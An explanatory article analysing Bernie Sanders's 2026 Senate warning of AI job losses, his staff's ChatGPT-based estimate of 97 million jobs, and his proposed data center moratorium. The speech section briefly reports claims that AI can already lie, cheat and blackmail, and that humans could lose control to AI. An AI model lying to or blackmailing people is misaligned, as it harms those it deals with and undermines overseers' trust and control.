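# Bernie Sanders's 2026 warning of AI job losses and his proposed ban on new data centers

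## The Senate speech of February 25, 2026

Bernie Sanders is an independent US senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. On February 25, 2026, he told the Senate that artificial intelligence (AI), automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade, and that he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centers. The speech is printed in full on pages S673 and S674 of the Congressional Record (2026), under the heading *Artificial Intelligence*.

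An AI data center is a building or site full of computers that companies use to train or run AI models. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, called data centers the prime infrastructure for training and expanding AI. A company that wants much more computing power, or "compute," usually has to build somewhere to house it. Sanders wants to slow AI down by limiting this construction, so he ended a speech about jobs with a proposal about data centers. He calls the proposal a "ban" and a "moratorium" interchangeably, though strictly a moratorium is a halt that lasts until a set date or until stated conditions hold.

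Sanders spoke as the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority side, of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). His staff can research and publish, but the majority's chair runs the committee. The figure of 100 million came from Sanders's minority staff, not from the committee as a whole. News From The States reported in *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (2026) that he is due to become chair in 2027.

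### The argument in order

Sanders began with the size of the change, citing a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and got "100 times the impact", which counts speed as if it were size. He also said that four companies were spending about $670 billion on data centers in 2026. He said this was ten times the nation's yearly spending on the Moon landing, measured as a share of the economy.

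Then he asked who is pushing this revolution, who will benefit and who will get hurt. He answered the first question by naming the billionaires Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel. He asked whether they had invested to help the 60 percent of Americans who live paycheck to paycheck, and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so." In his view, they wanted more wealth and power. He offered no direct evidence of their motives here, but the claim matters to the rest of the speech because his case for a halt is largely about who gets to decide.

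Sanders then read out predictions by AI executives that machines would do most or all human work, and conceded that they might be exaggerating. He also cited his staff's estimate that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost, including those of 47 percent of truck drivers, 64 percent of accountants and 89 percent of fast food workers. As signs that the change had already started, he mentioned a ride in a self-driving Waymo car in San Francisco, driverless trucks in Texas, and a Stanford study of young workers' employment.

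People who lose work to a machine have usually been told to learn to do something else. Sanders gave the example of a truck driver who is told to go into computer programming, and argued that this advice fails if AI takes the programming job too. He asked how displaced workers would find new jobs "if there are no new jobs to find", and how they would feed their families or pay for housing. He said he was not aware of anyone in Congress who was even discussing the problem seriously.

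Sanders also said that work gives people meaning and a sense of being useful, whether they are doctors or snowplow operators, and that many people know each other through their jobs. Mass unemployment would take away those connections as well as income. Generous benefits could replace the income without restoring the meaning or connections.

Sanders then turned from the loss of human contact to children. He cited a poll by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, in which 72 percent of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship and more than half said they did so regularly. He asked what it means for young people to form friendships with AI, and whether anyone who had watched the past 20 years of social media would trust the same companies with more power over children.

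His fifth subject was loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whom Sanders called "the godfather of AI", had told him there was a real chance that humans could lose control to AI. Researchers in California had told him that the companies were building the plane as they flew it. Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations, a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and that even the people who build these systems do not fully understand how they reach decisions. He said AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail, and asked what it would be able to do in ten years.

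Sanders last discussed AI's use of electricity and water. AI's calculations require huge data centers, and he cited one that Meta is building in Louisiana. He said it would be the size of Manhattan and use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes, but he gave no comparable figure for water.

### The ban and its three purposes

Only after all this did Sanders announce the bill, "for all of these reasons". The halt, he said, would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up." He gave three purposes for it:

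1. to work out how AI can benefit workers and not just a handful of billionaires;
2. to work out how to make AI safe and effective, and prevent dangerous outcomes;
3. to work out how to keep AI from harming the environment or raising the cost of electricity.

In each case, the moratorium would only allow time for a later law or agreement to provide the protection. Sanders did not tell the Senate how long the halt should last or what would end it. He did not claim that a ban on construction would by itself save a particular number of jobs.

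The three purposes need different evidence, and the job forecast bears on the first. Someone could dismiss the figure of 100 million and still support a halt because of electricity bills. Even if the figure is right, stopping construction in the United States might not keep anyone employed. Sanders presented the reasons as a single case, which makes political sense because a voter needs only one of them. But a good argument for one purpose can then make the others seem better supported than they are.

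Sanders anticipated the objection that a pause would give China the lead. He said the United States should not be racing anyone to be first to eliminate millions of jobs or first to build an AI that destroys the planet. That answers the objection if winning the race would be bad for the winner. A senator who thinks the winner would gain military or economic power would not accept that premise. Sanders did not argue the point further, except to say that a halt would give countries time to work together.

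### From the staff report to the bill

The forecast predates the proposed ban and first appeared with different remedies. The 100 million figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which the Senate HELP Committee minority staff published on October 6, 2025. Its recommendations included a 32-hour workweek with no loss in pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, seats for workers on corporate boards and stronger unions, but not a halt to data center construction. The recommended measures would share the gains from automation or soften its effects, while a moratorium is meant to slow the technology itself.

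Sanders first called for a national moratorium on December 16, 2025, in a video on social media. Davidson reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. More than 200 advocacy groups had asked congressional leaders for such a halt that month, according to Noor in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The groups, led by the environmental organization Food and Water Watch, were concerned about electricity bills and the climate. Sanders took up their demand out of concern for jobs and children's development, and Davidson noted that he did not mention data centers' effect on the climate. In the video, as Futurism quoted it, Sanders asked how people will survive without an income, a question he repeated word for word in the February speech.

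In mid-February 2026, during a Senate recess, Sanders went to California to meet leaders of the AI industry, whom he would not name. Before the trip he told reporters that nobody could predict the next few years with certainty and that he would introduce moratorium legislation when he returned, VTDigger reported. On February 20 he appeared at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley. The Stanford Daily reported an audience of more than 1,000 in *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026). Sanders asked the students who is pushing AI, who benefits and who gets hurt, the same three questions he put to the Senate five days later.

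The first public disagreement over the ban that month came from Khanna, an ally who shared the stage with Sanders. He shared Sanders's worry about billionaires but opposed the ban. According to Gambino, in *'Slow this thing down'*, Khanna wanted to "steer" AI and let data centers grow under a "Singapore model" that stresses renewable energy and efficient water use.

Three days after the Stanford event, Denver's mayor and members of its city council announced that they planned to halt new data centers while they reviewed the city's rules. The Denver Gazette reported in *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026) that they expected the pause to last several months. The city later adopted a moratorium of up to a year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. On the day of Denver's announcement, Sanders's office released his statement *Yes.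 We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, in which he recalled that people had seen his idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier. "Well, not anymore," he wrote. By then he had added land, water and electricity costs to his reasons, but he insisted that they were not the only ones.

The Senate speech followed two days later. On March 25, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, presented the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The three purposes were the same, but safety now came first and workers second. The sponsors also added a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards, and they gave the halt an end point. The draft text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts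 legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. On December 2, 2026, Sanders returned to the Senate floor to call AI a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

### How Sanders worded the forecast

In the speech, Sanders said that the technology "could replace" nearly 100 million jobs. The staff had used the same verb for their figure of 97 million. He dropped that qualification a moment later, when he said that the report "talks about the loss of" 64 percent of accountants' jobs. He had been less careful still two days earlier, when he wrote in the statement on Denver that AI "will likely" have a catastrophic impact and eliminate "tens of millions" of jobs. That is a stronger prediction about fewer jobs, and it is easy to confuse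 with the claim in the speech.

He also called the report "well-researched". He did not tell the Senate that the percentages for truck drivers, accountants and fast food workers came from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to rate the tasks in each job. A senator who heard only the speech could fairly have assumed that the trucking figure came from a study of the industry. The staff did explain the method in the report, and *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which Sanders's office published the same day, credited a "ChatGPT-based model". *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (Axios, 2025) described the analysis the same way.

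The speech also left out the staff's caveats. The staff had written that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations. They described the result as one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Including these caveats would have made the speech less forceful but more accurate. Sanders also warned that AI can lie and that its makers do not fully understand its decisions, which is a little odd given that the speech's biggest number came from asking an AI model.

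### Exposure, displacement and net job loss

Arguments about AI and work often go wrong because people use one word for three quantities. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. *Displacement* is the loss of existing jobs because machines take over the work. *Net job loss* is the number of jobs displaced minus the number created over the same period.

If a town has 100 bookkeepers and AI could do or help with 60 percent of their tasks, their exposure is 60 percent. Their employers might respond by cutting 20 of the jobs and giving the other 80 bookkeepers different work, which would make displacement 20. If businesses in the town create 15 new jobs over the same years, the net job loss is 5. Exposure alone doesn't determine displacement or net job loss, which depend on what employers do with the technology, what it costs, and what customers want to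 buy.

The staff's 97 million is a displacement figure derived from something close to exposure. They converted ChatGPT's ratings of tasks into a percentage of employees "displaced" in each occupation and subtracted nothing for jobs that the economy might create. They argued, as Sanders did about the truck driver, that new jobs might not make up the difference because machines could take those jobs too. If that is right, net job loss would nearly equal displacement. Otherwise, tens of millions of people could lose their current jobs while total employment falls by far less or not at all.

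## How the committee's staff used ChatGPT to estimate the job losses

The estimate of 97 million lost jobs began with the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US Labor Department database that breaks each occupation into tasks. O*NET labels the central tasks "core" and the rest "supplemental." The Senate HELP Committee minority staff used three paragraphs of a 25-page report to explain how they got from these tasks to a number of jobs.

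### From tasks to jobs

The calculation had five steps:

1. The staff took the database's list of 867 occupations and found detailed tasks for 774 of them. This gave them 15,638 tasks (11,905 core and 3,733 supplemental), or about 20 per occupation.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, a model made by OpenAI, how far machines could automate each task in the next ten years. It had four levels to choose from: not at all, with a "human-in-the-loop," partially, or fully. The question covered automated machines as well as AI software.
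3. They combined the ratings into an "automation score" for each occupation, giving a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one.
4. They converted each score to a percentage of employees displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the occupation's employment in 2023, as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and added up the results.

The staff did not explain how the fourth step turns a statement about tasks into one about people. They also did not say how many points each of the four levels was worth or print the question they put to the model, and the report has no technical appendix. A task that still needs a "human-in-the-loop," a person who checks the machine's work or steps in when it fails, could reasonably count for a little or a lot. The staff listed this level before "partially automated," but it isn't clear that it ranks lower.

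### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 people work as ferry ticket clerks, an occupation invented for this example, and that the model rates their five tasks like this:

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell tickets | Core | 2 | Fully automated |
| Answer questions about sailings | Core | 2 | Partially automated |
| Settle disputes over refunds | Core | 2 | Human in the loop |
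| Count the cash drawer | Supplemental | 1 | Fully automated |
| Help passengers with luggage | Supplemental | 1 | Not automated |

Calculating a score requires a number for each level, assumed here to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in the order the staff listed them. Multiplying each task's value by its weight gives 2 for selling tickets, 4/3 for answering questions, 2/3 for settling disputes, 1 for counting cash and 0 for luggage. These add up to 5 and the weights add up to 8, so the score is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If the conversion treats that score as the share of workers displaced, 62,500 clerks lose their jobs.

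Other values give other answers, even though the model's ratings stay the same:

| Assumed values (none, human in the loop, partial, full) | Score | Clerks displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 37.5% | 37,500 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 56.25% | 56,250 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 62.5% | 62,500 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 87.5% | 87,500 |

The result depends just as much on the rule for converting automated work into job losses. If employers cut only one job for every two jobs' worth of automated work, the 62,500 falls to 31,250.

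The staff appear to have counted one group of workers twice. Their results list home health aides and personal care aides as separate occupations, with the first losing 1,574,601 jobs (40 percent) and the second losing 973,098 (25 percent). The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines these aides into one group, which it projected would grow by 820,500 jobs, or 20.7 percent, between 2023 and 2033. That implies about 3.96 million workers in 2023. Dividing each of the staff's losses by its percentage gives about 3.9 million workers, so they appear to have used the whole group's employment for each occupation. This would inflate the total by between 1 and 1.6 million jobs, a small error relative to 97 million.

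The same rows suggest how the scoring worked. If the group had 3,961,900 workers, the two losses equal 31/78 and 14/57 of that number, to the nearest job. Both denominators are multiples of three, which would tend to happen if the staff used values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and then treated the score as the share of workers displaced. Two rows are weak evidence for a rule that covered 774 occupations, but such a close fit is unlikely to be an accident. Under that rule, an occupation in which every task still needed a human in the loop would lose a third of its workers.

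### The results

The staff published figures for the 20 occupations with the largest predicted losses. These are seven of them:

| Occupation | Share of jobs replaced | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 |
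| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 |
| Personal care aides | 25% | 973,098 |

The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* pointed out that more than half of the jobs would disappear in 15 of the 20 occupations. The Hill called the 20 the most affected workforces, but the staff had ranked them by the number of jobs lost. Personal care aides made the list with a loss of 25 percent because there are so many of them, while a small occupation would not make it even if it lost nearly all its jobs.

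The 20 occupations account for about 32.3 million lost jobs, a third of the total. The other 64.7 million are spread over more than 750 occupations for which the staff published no figures, so outsiders cannot check them. The staff also left out some military and creative jobs, as well as the occupations without detailed tasks. Those omissions would make the total too low, while the double count of aides makes it too high.

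The 97 million jobs equal about 58 percent of all U.S. jobs in 2023. In *Employment Projections* (2024), the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that the United States would add 6.7 million jobs between 2023 and 2033 and reach 174.6 million, which puts the 2023 total at about 167.9 million.

Many of the largest projected losses are in physical work. Using ChatGPT, the staff estimated that machines would replace 81 percent of the workers who move freight and stock by hand and 61 percent of janitors. A chatbot can't unload a truck or mop a floor, so these estimates are forecasts about robots.

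The 47 percent figure for truck drivers is an average over all of a driver's tasks, not a prediction that 47 percent of trucks will drive themselves. Core tasks count double, but the average doesn't otherwise account for how much of the day each task takes. It may be far from the actual share of drivers who lose their jobs, which could be much higher if trucks become able to drive themselves on every route, or close to zero if they can't.

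### The study that the staff built on

The staff wrote that they were "building on previous research" and cited *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at OpenAI. The researchers asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. They sorted tasks into three groups: no exposure, direct exposure if a chatbot alone would save that much time, and indirect exposure if someone would first have to build more software around the model. Their main measure counted indirect exposure half as much as direct exposure.

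Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. They said this measure of exposure did not separate helping workers from displacing them, and they did not predict how quickly businesses would adopt the technology.

The minority staff kept the earlier study's task database, its double weight for core tasks and its use of a GPT model as a rater. They asked about automation instead of time savings, added robots and a ten-year horizon, and multiplied the result by employment. Each of these changes could be defended, but together they produce a forecast that the earlier study did not make or test.

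Adding robots changes which jobs look most vulnerable. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tended to rise with pay. Among the occupations that need the least preparation, none had more than half of its tasks exposed on their main measure. Their scores also correlated negatively with earlier measures of exposure to robots. The largest entry in the staff's table is fast food, followed by customer service and moving freight. The earlier study therefore gives little support to the staff's numbers for fast food and freight.

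The earlier team also had people rate the tasks, and treated the human ratings as their primary results. On their main measure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 65.6 percent of the time. When the researchers reworded the instructions, GPT-4 agreed with its own earlier ratings 76 percent of the time. They warned that their raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They also wrote that their analysis would largely fail if jobs cannot really be broken down into tasks. The committee staff's estimate relies on the same assumption. The staff did not report any human ratings, or any results from rewording the instructions or repeating the run.

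### What the calculation leaves out

In the summary and again below the results, the staff called their work a "basic analysis" and warned of "tremendous uncertainty about the real capabilities of AI and automation" and about how the economy, governments and markets would respond. But their tables give losses down to the single job, with no ranges. In the press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote that AI could replace "up to 97 million jobs," which makes the number sound like an upper limit. The staff had calculated it as a single estimate, and nothing in their method makes it a maximum.

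The staff say they asked GPT-4.1 what machines could do. The score therefore leaves out cost, speed of adoption and regulation, which largely determine whether a worker keeps a job. A robot that can assemble a hamburger may cost more than the person who does it now. A restaurant chain might wait until its present kitchens wear out, so a machine that exists in 2035 may not be in every restaurant by then. The law may require a hospital to keep a nurse in charge, even if software could do much of the nurse's work.

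The estimate leaves out demand as well as new jobs. If AI makes accounting cheaper, more small businesses might pay for it, and some accountants would keep their jobs even though each client needs less of their time. Care aides show how much this can matter. In the staff's model, 40 percent of home health aides lose their jobs over ten years, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the combined group of care aides to grow by a fifth over a similar period. The bureau could be wrong, but it was projecting how many aides would have jobs, while the staff were rating the aides' tasks.

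Researchers who use AI to rate tasks are usually careful to distinguish exposure from job losses. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) had eight AI models rate 2.7 million tasks from British civil service job advertisements. They put the value of the exposed work at about 36 percent of the salary bill, but said this was not a forecast of savings. They wrote that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome." Legal duties, old computer systems, purchasing rules and managers' choices all affect whether exposure leads to either.

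The staff partly answer this by assuming that corporations push ahead aggressively. That assumption covers the speed of adoption, and perhaps cost if robots become cheap, but not regulation or customers who want more of a service once its price falls. The next section uses economic theory to explain why job losses can differ from exposure.

### The critics

Critics raised several of these objections within days. The day after the report came out, Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, wrote that the staff seemed to have treated the share of a job's tasks that machines could do as the share of workers who would lose their jobs. He called the method "fuzzy" and said he might have misread it, but the arithmetic for the care aides suggests that he read it correctly. He also uploaded the report to ChatGPT and asked whether its method was sound. The answer was harsh,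 but it is weak evidence against the report if a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence in its favor.

In *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, the journalist Mark Sullivan (2025) doubted that ChatGPT had a reliable view of AI's effects on work today, let alone in ten years. He added that a task taking up a tenth of someone's time might resist automation and save the whole job. A weighted average can't show this, or the opposite case of the truck driver, whose job can disappear when its main task is automated. Sullivan still thought Sanders was right to warn of job losses, because he expected widespread disruption whatever the exact number.

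Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, compared the figure with ordinary job turnover in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025). He estimated that Americans leave or lose between 480 and 720 million jobs in a decade anyway, so 100 million would be roughly a fifth of the total or less. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but ordinary turnover includes jobs that are filled again. When a waiter quits, the restaurant usually hires another. The staff were counting jobs that no person would hold afterwards.

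Rinehart's stronger criticism was that the staff said little about what automation costs a firm or how work shifts between people and machines. He also recalled that a small change in method had once cut an estimate of the share of jobs at risk from 47 percent to 9 percent. The staff do not appear to have replied publicly to any of these critics, though they concede part of the criticism in their own caveats.

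### How far AI models agree when they rate jobs

Even if the staff's method is sound, another model might have given a different answer. Nobody seems to have repeated their exact exercise, but researchers have tested several similar ones.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and the field's most common set of instructions. The average exposure score differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model. The committee's staff expected 64 percent of accountants' jobs to be lost, but while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less so.

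A British team tried to find out where such differences come from. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, and changed one part of the process at a time. They measured how well one set of ratings reproduced the order of another, with 1 meaning a perfect match:

| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
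|---|---|
| Nothing except random variation (two models tested) | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the question | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

So asking the same model again changes little, while switching to a different version can change the ratings as much as switching to another company's model. These figures describe the order of the ratings, which was fairly similar across models. The size of the scores varied far more. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. The scores also depended heavily on the definition used. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half of the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, although the order barely changed.

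The studies disagree about how reliable the rankings are. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings barely correlate, while *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reported strong agreement between three models that rated nearly 18,000 tasks. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Henseke's team let each model spread its answer over several levels. When they made a model pick a single category, as the older instructions do, the result matched that model's own spread-out ratings at only 0.57. The staff also used single categories, so their ratings may be less stable.

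Wording can matter even more for single tasks. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) tested four ways of asking how much AI could help with 329 tasks. The wording explained 22 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with only 14 percent for the tasks themselves. The ranking of whole occupations was much more stable, because averaging partly cancels out the errors on individual tasks.

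The 97 million that Sanders took from the report adds up the levels of GPT-4.1's ratings, and levels are where models differ most. A second model would quite likely have supported a claim that customer service jobs are more vulnerable than nursing jobs, but it could have given a very different total. Across Henseke's nine models, average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. If GPT-4.1 sat at the top of a similar range, the model at the bottom would have given about 61 million. With the 3.6-fold gap that Yin and colleagues found, the total would have been about 27 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the questions were different. GPT-4.1's ratings might also be relatively low, in which case other models would have given a higher total.

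Even if the models agreed, their ratings could still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, including years of articles about which jobs AI will take, and may share the same mistakes. Henseke and colleagues pointed out that averaging nine models cannot remove an error that all nine make. Yin's team called the approach "circular" because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared exposure scores for 756 occupations with a measure of observed AI use from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The scores from the OpenAI-led study had a correlation of 0.64 with that measure, and the best new version reached 0.69. So the ratings contain information about where people use AI now. But they can't confirm a forecast of job losses, because people can use a tool at work without losing the work to it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure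 is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that nobody can yet compare these predictions with outcomes.

In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin advised continuing to use exposure scores but publishing a range from several methods instead of a single number. The staff could have run the same 15,638 tasks through a few other models, tried different values for the four levels, and published the lowest and highest totals beside the 97 million.

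## What economic theory and forecasters say about job losses

The committee's staff counted the work that machines might take over and stopped there. Many economists who study automation also treat a job as a bundle of tasks, but they go on to ask what happens to prices, demand and new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, described three effects:

1. Machines displace people from tasks, which reduces the need for labor.
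2. Production gets cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left to spend elsewhere. Either way, employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
3. New tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that they do them relatively well for what they cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "reinstatement."

They argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labor, while automation can raise it or lower it.

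### Why demand matters

Suppose that 100 people prepare tax returns. In this invented case each of them completes 200 returns a year, and customers pay $300 per return, all of it for labor. Software then takes over the tasks that fill half of their time, at a cost of $30 per return. The price falls to $180, of which $150 pays for labor. Each preparer can now complete 400 returns a year, so the number of jobs depends on how many returns people buy:

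| Returns sold per year | Preparers employed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (as before) | 50 |
| 30,000 | 75 |
| 40,000 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 150 |

Sales have to double to save all 100 jobs, so customers must spend $7.2 million a year instead of $6 million. Sales of tax returns are unlikely to double, since each customer needs only one a year. Doubling is more plausible for legal advice, which many people go without because of the price. In general, if machines take over a share *a* of the working time, sales must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep everyone employed. They must double if machines do half of the work and grow tenfold if machines do 90 percent.

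The cost of the software matters too. If it cost $140 per return, the price would fall only to $290. Employers would still have a reason to buy it and the preparers would still lose half their work, but few new customers would come. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies." AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues by the same logic that workers as a group should hope AI is much better than people at the jobs it takes, as long as other parts of the economy still need human labor.

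New tasks could make up for some of the loss. If checking the software's work created 20 jobs, employment in the first row would be 70 instead of 50. According to the Carnegie Endowment, six in ten jobs held in 2018 were in lines of work that had emerged since 1940. But new work may not keep pace with job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

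### When machines can do the new tasks too

Sanders's example of a truck driver who retrains as a programmer, only to find that AI does the programming, challenges the idea of reinstatement. A new task helps displaced workers only if employers would rather give it to a person than to a machine. Earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks, so this was usually true. A power loom could replace a weaver but could not do the clerical work in the mill's office.

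Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a fuller version of this argument in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology." The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted four reasons Amodei gave for expecting AI to differ from earlier technologies. AI is advancing faster. It covers a wide range of mental work, so a displaced worker's next job may be as vulnerable as the last. It tends to replace people by level of ability instead of by trade, which makes retraining harder for those at lower levels. Developers can also quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave some work for people.

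The best-known economic reply is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent operating. Similarly, companies with limited computing power might use it for their most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Amodei accepts the principle but thinks it would no longer protect jobs if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, because even a tiny cost of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit of employing them. He adds that wages might be very low even if people still had something to offer.

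He also doubts that workers can count on moving into physical jobs or jobs that call for a human touch, though he is less certain about the latter. Physical jobs matter more to Sanders's argument because much of his staff's estimate depends on robots.

### The executives' predictions

To show that this could happen soon, Sanders quoted four people with large stakes in AI. His quotations are mostly close to the originals, but he left out conditions and dates that affect what they mean.

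Elon Musk wrote "AI and robots will replace all jobs" in a post on X in October 2025. He said that working would become optional, like growing vegetables instead of buying them. Sanders quoted the post a month later in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. The post gave no date, but at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum that November, Musk repeated that work would be optional and said this was 10 to 20 years away, according to The American Bazaar. Most of that range lies beyond the staff's ten-year window, so it is too early to judge his prediction. Sanders quoted Musk to ask how people would survive without work, whereas Musk was describing a world in which they could live well without it.

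On *The Tonight Show* in February 2025, host Jimmy Fallon asked Bill Gates whether the world would still need humans, and Gates answered, "Not for most things." Sanders quoted him as saying that humans "won't be needed for most things," which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Gates also thought that people would keep some activities, such as playing baseball, for themselves. Sanders gave no time frame in the speech, though the U.S. Senate draft of his bill adds "over the next decade" and mentions making products, delivering packages and growing food. Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026) reported that Gates issued a new warning in August about widespread job losses, and that Sanders endorsed the warning.

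Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. Sanders told the Senate that, according to Suleyman, most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. In the Financial Times interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman was referring to the work of people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers when he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated." As the tax example shows, a profession can lose half of its tasks without losing any workers. Fortune (2026) reported the interview on February 13, so the deadline, between February and August 2027, has not yet passed.

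Two of the quotations are from Amodei, who said that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" and that it would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within "a few years." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) shows that he made the second claim on the condition that "the exponential continues," which he called "not certain," though he thought a decade of progress supported it. Sanders left the condition out and said that recent breakthroughs had made the timing clear.

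Amodei's forecasts about jobs have changed several times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traced them from May 2025, when Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In the January essay, he kept the same share and time frame but wrote that AI would "disrupt" the jobs, which may not mean eliminating them. The original one-to-five-year range runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026.

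Amodei sounded more hopeful at an event in New York in May 2026. He said that "if you automate 90% of the job," people do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connected this to two ideas that Amodei mentioned. Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the slowest part of a process limits its speed, so the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. The Jevons paradox is that people may use more of something when it becomes more efficient, as happened with coal in the 19th century. Amdahl's law explains why productivity might rise tenfold, but jobs survive only if the Jevons effect is strong enough that customers buy ten times as much.

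Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption." Faster change gives customers less time to find new uses for a cheaper service and workers less time to retrain. By June he was more pessimistic again, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

### What the executives know and what they sell

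People who run AI companies can use models before anyone else and see how customers work with them, so they have better information than most outsiders about what AI will soon be able to do. They know much less about how many restaurants will buy robots, or how many more people would hire a lawyer if lawyers were cheaper.

AI executives have commercial reasons both to predict mass job losses and to avoid predicting them. An executive who predicts the end of office work is also describing a huge market to investors. Microsoft sells the AI assistant Copilot and, as The Decoder pointed out, has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. But such predictions also make regulation more likely, and Sanders used the executives' words to argue for stopping construction of their data centers. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei's optimism in May might reflect either new evidence or the political trouble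 his earlier warnings had caused. The political explanation fits poorly with his return to warnings a month later.

Other people with similar interests disagree with him. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of "AI-washing," or blaming AI for layoffs. The draft bill also quotes Jim Farley of Ford, which mainly sells cars. He expects AI to eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade. People who profit from AI make such different predictions that the profit motive alone is a poor guide to who is right.

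### What other forecasters expect

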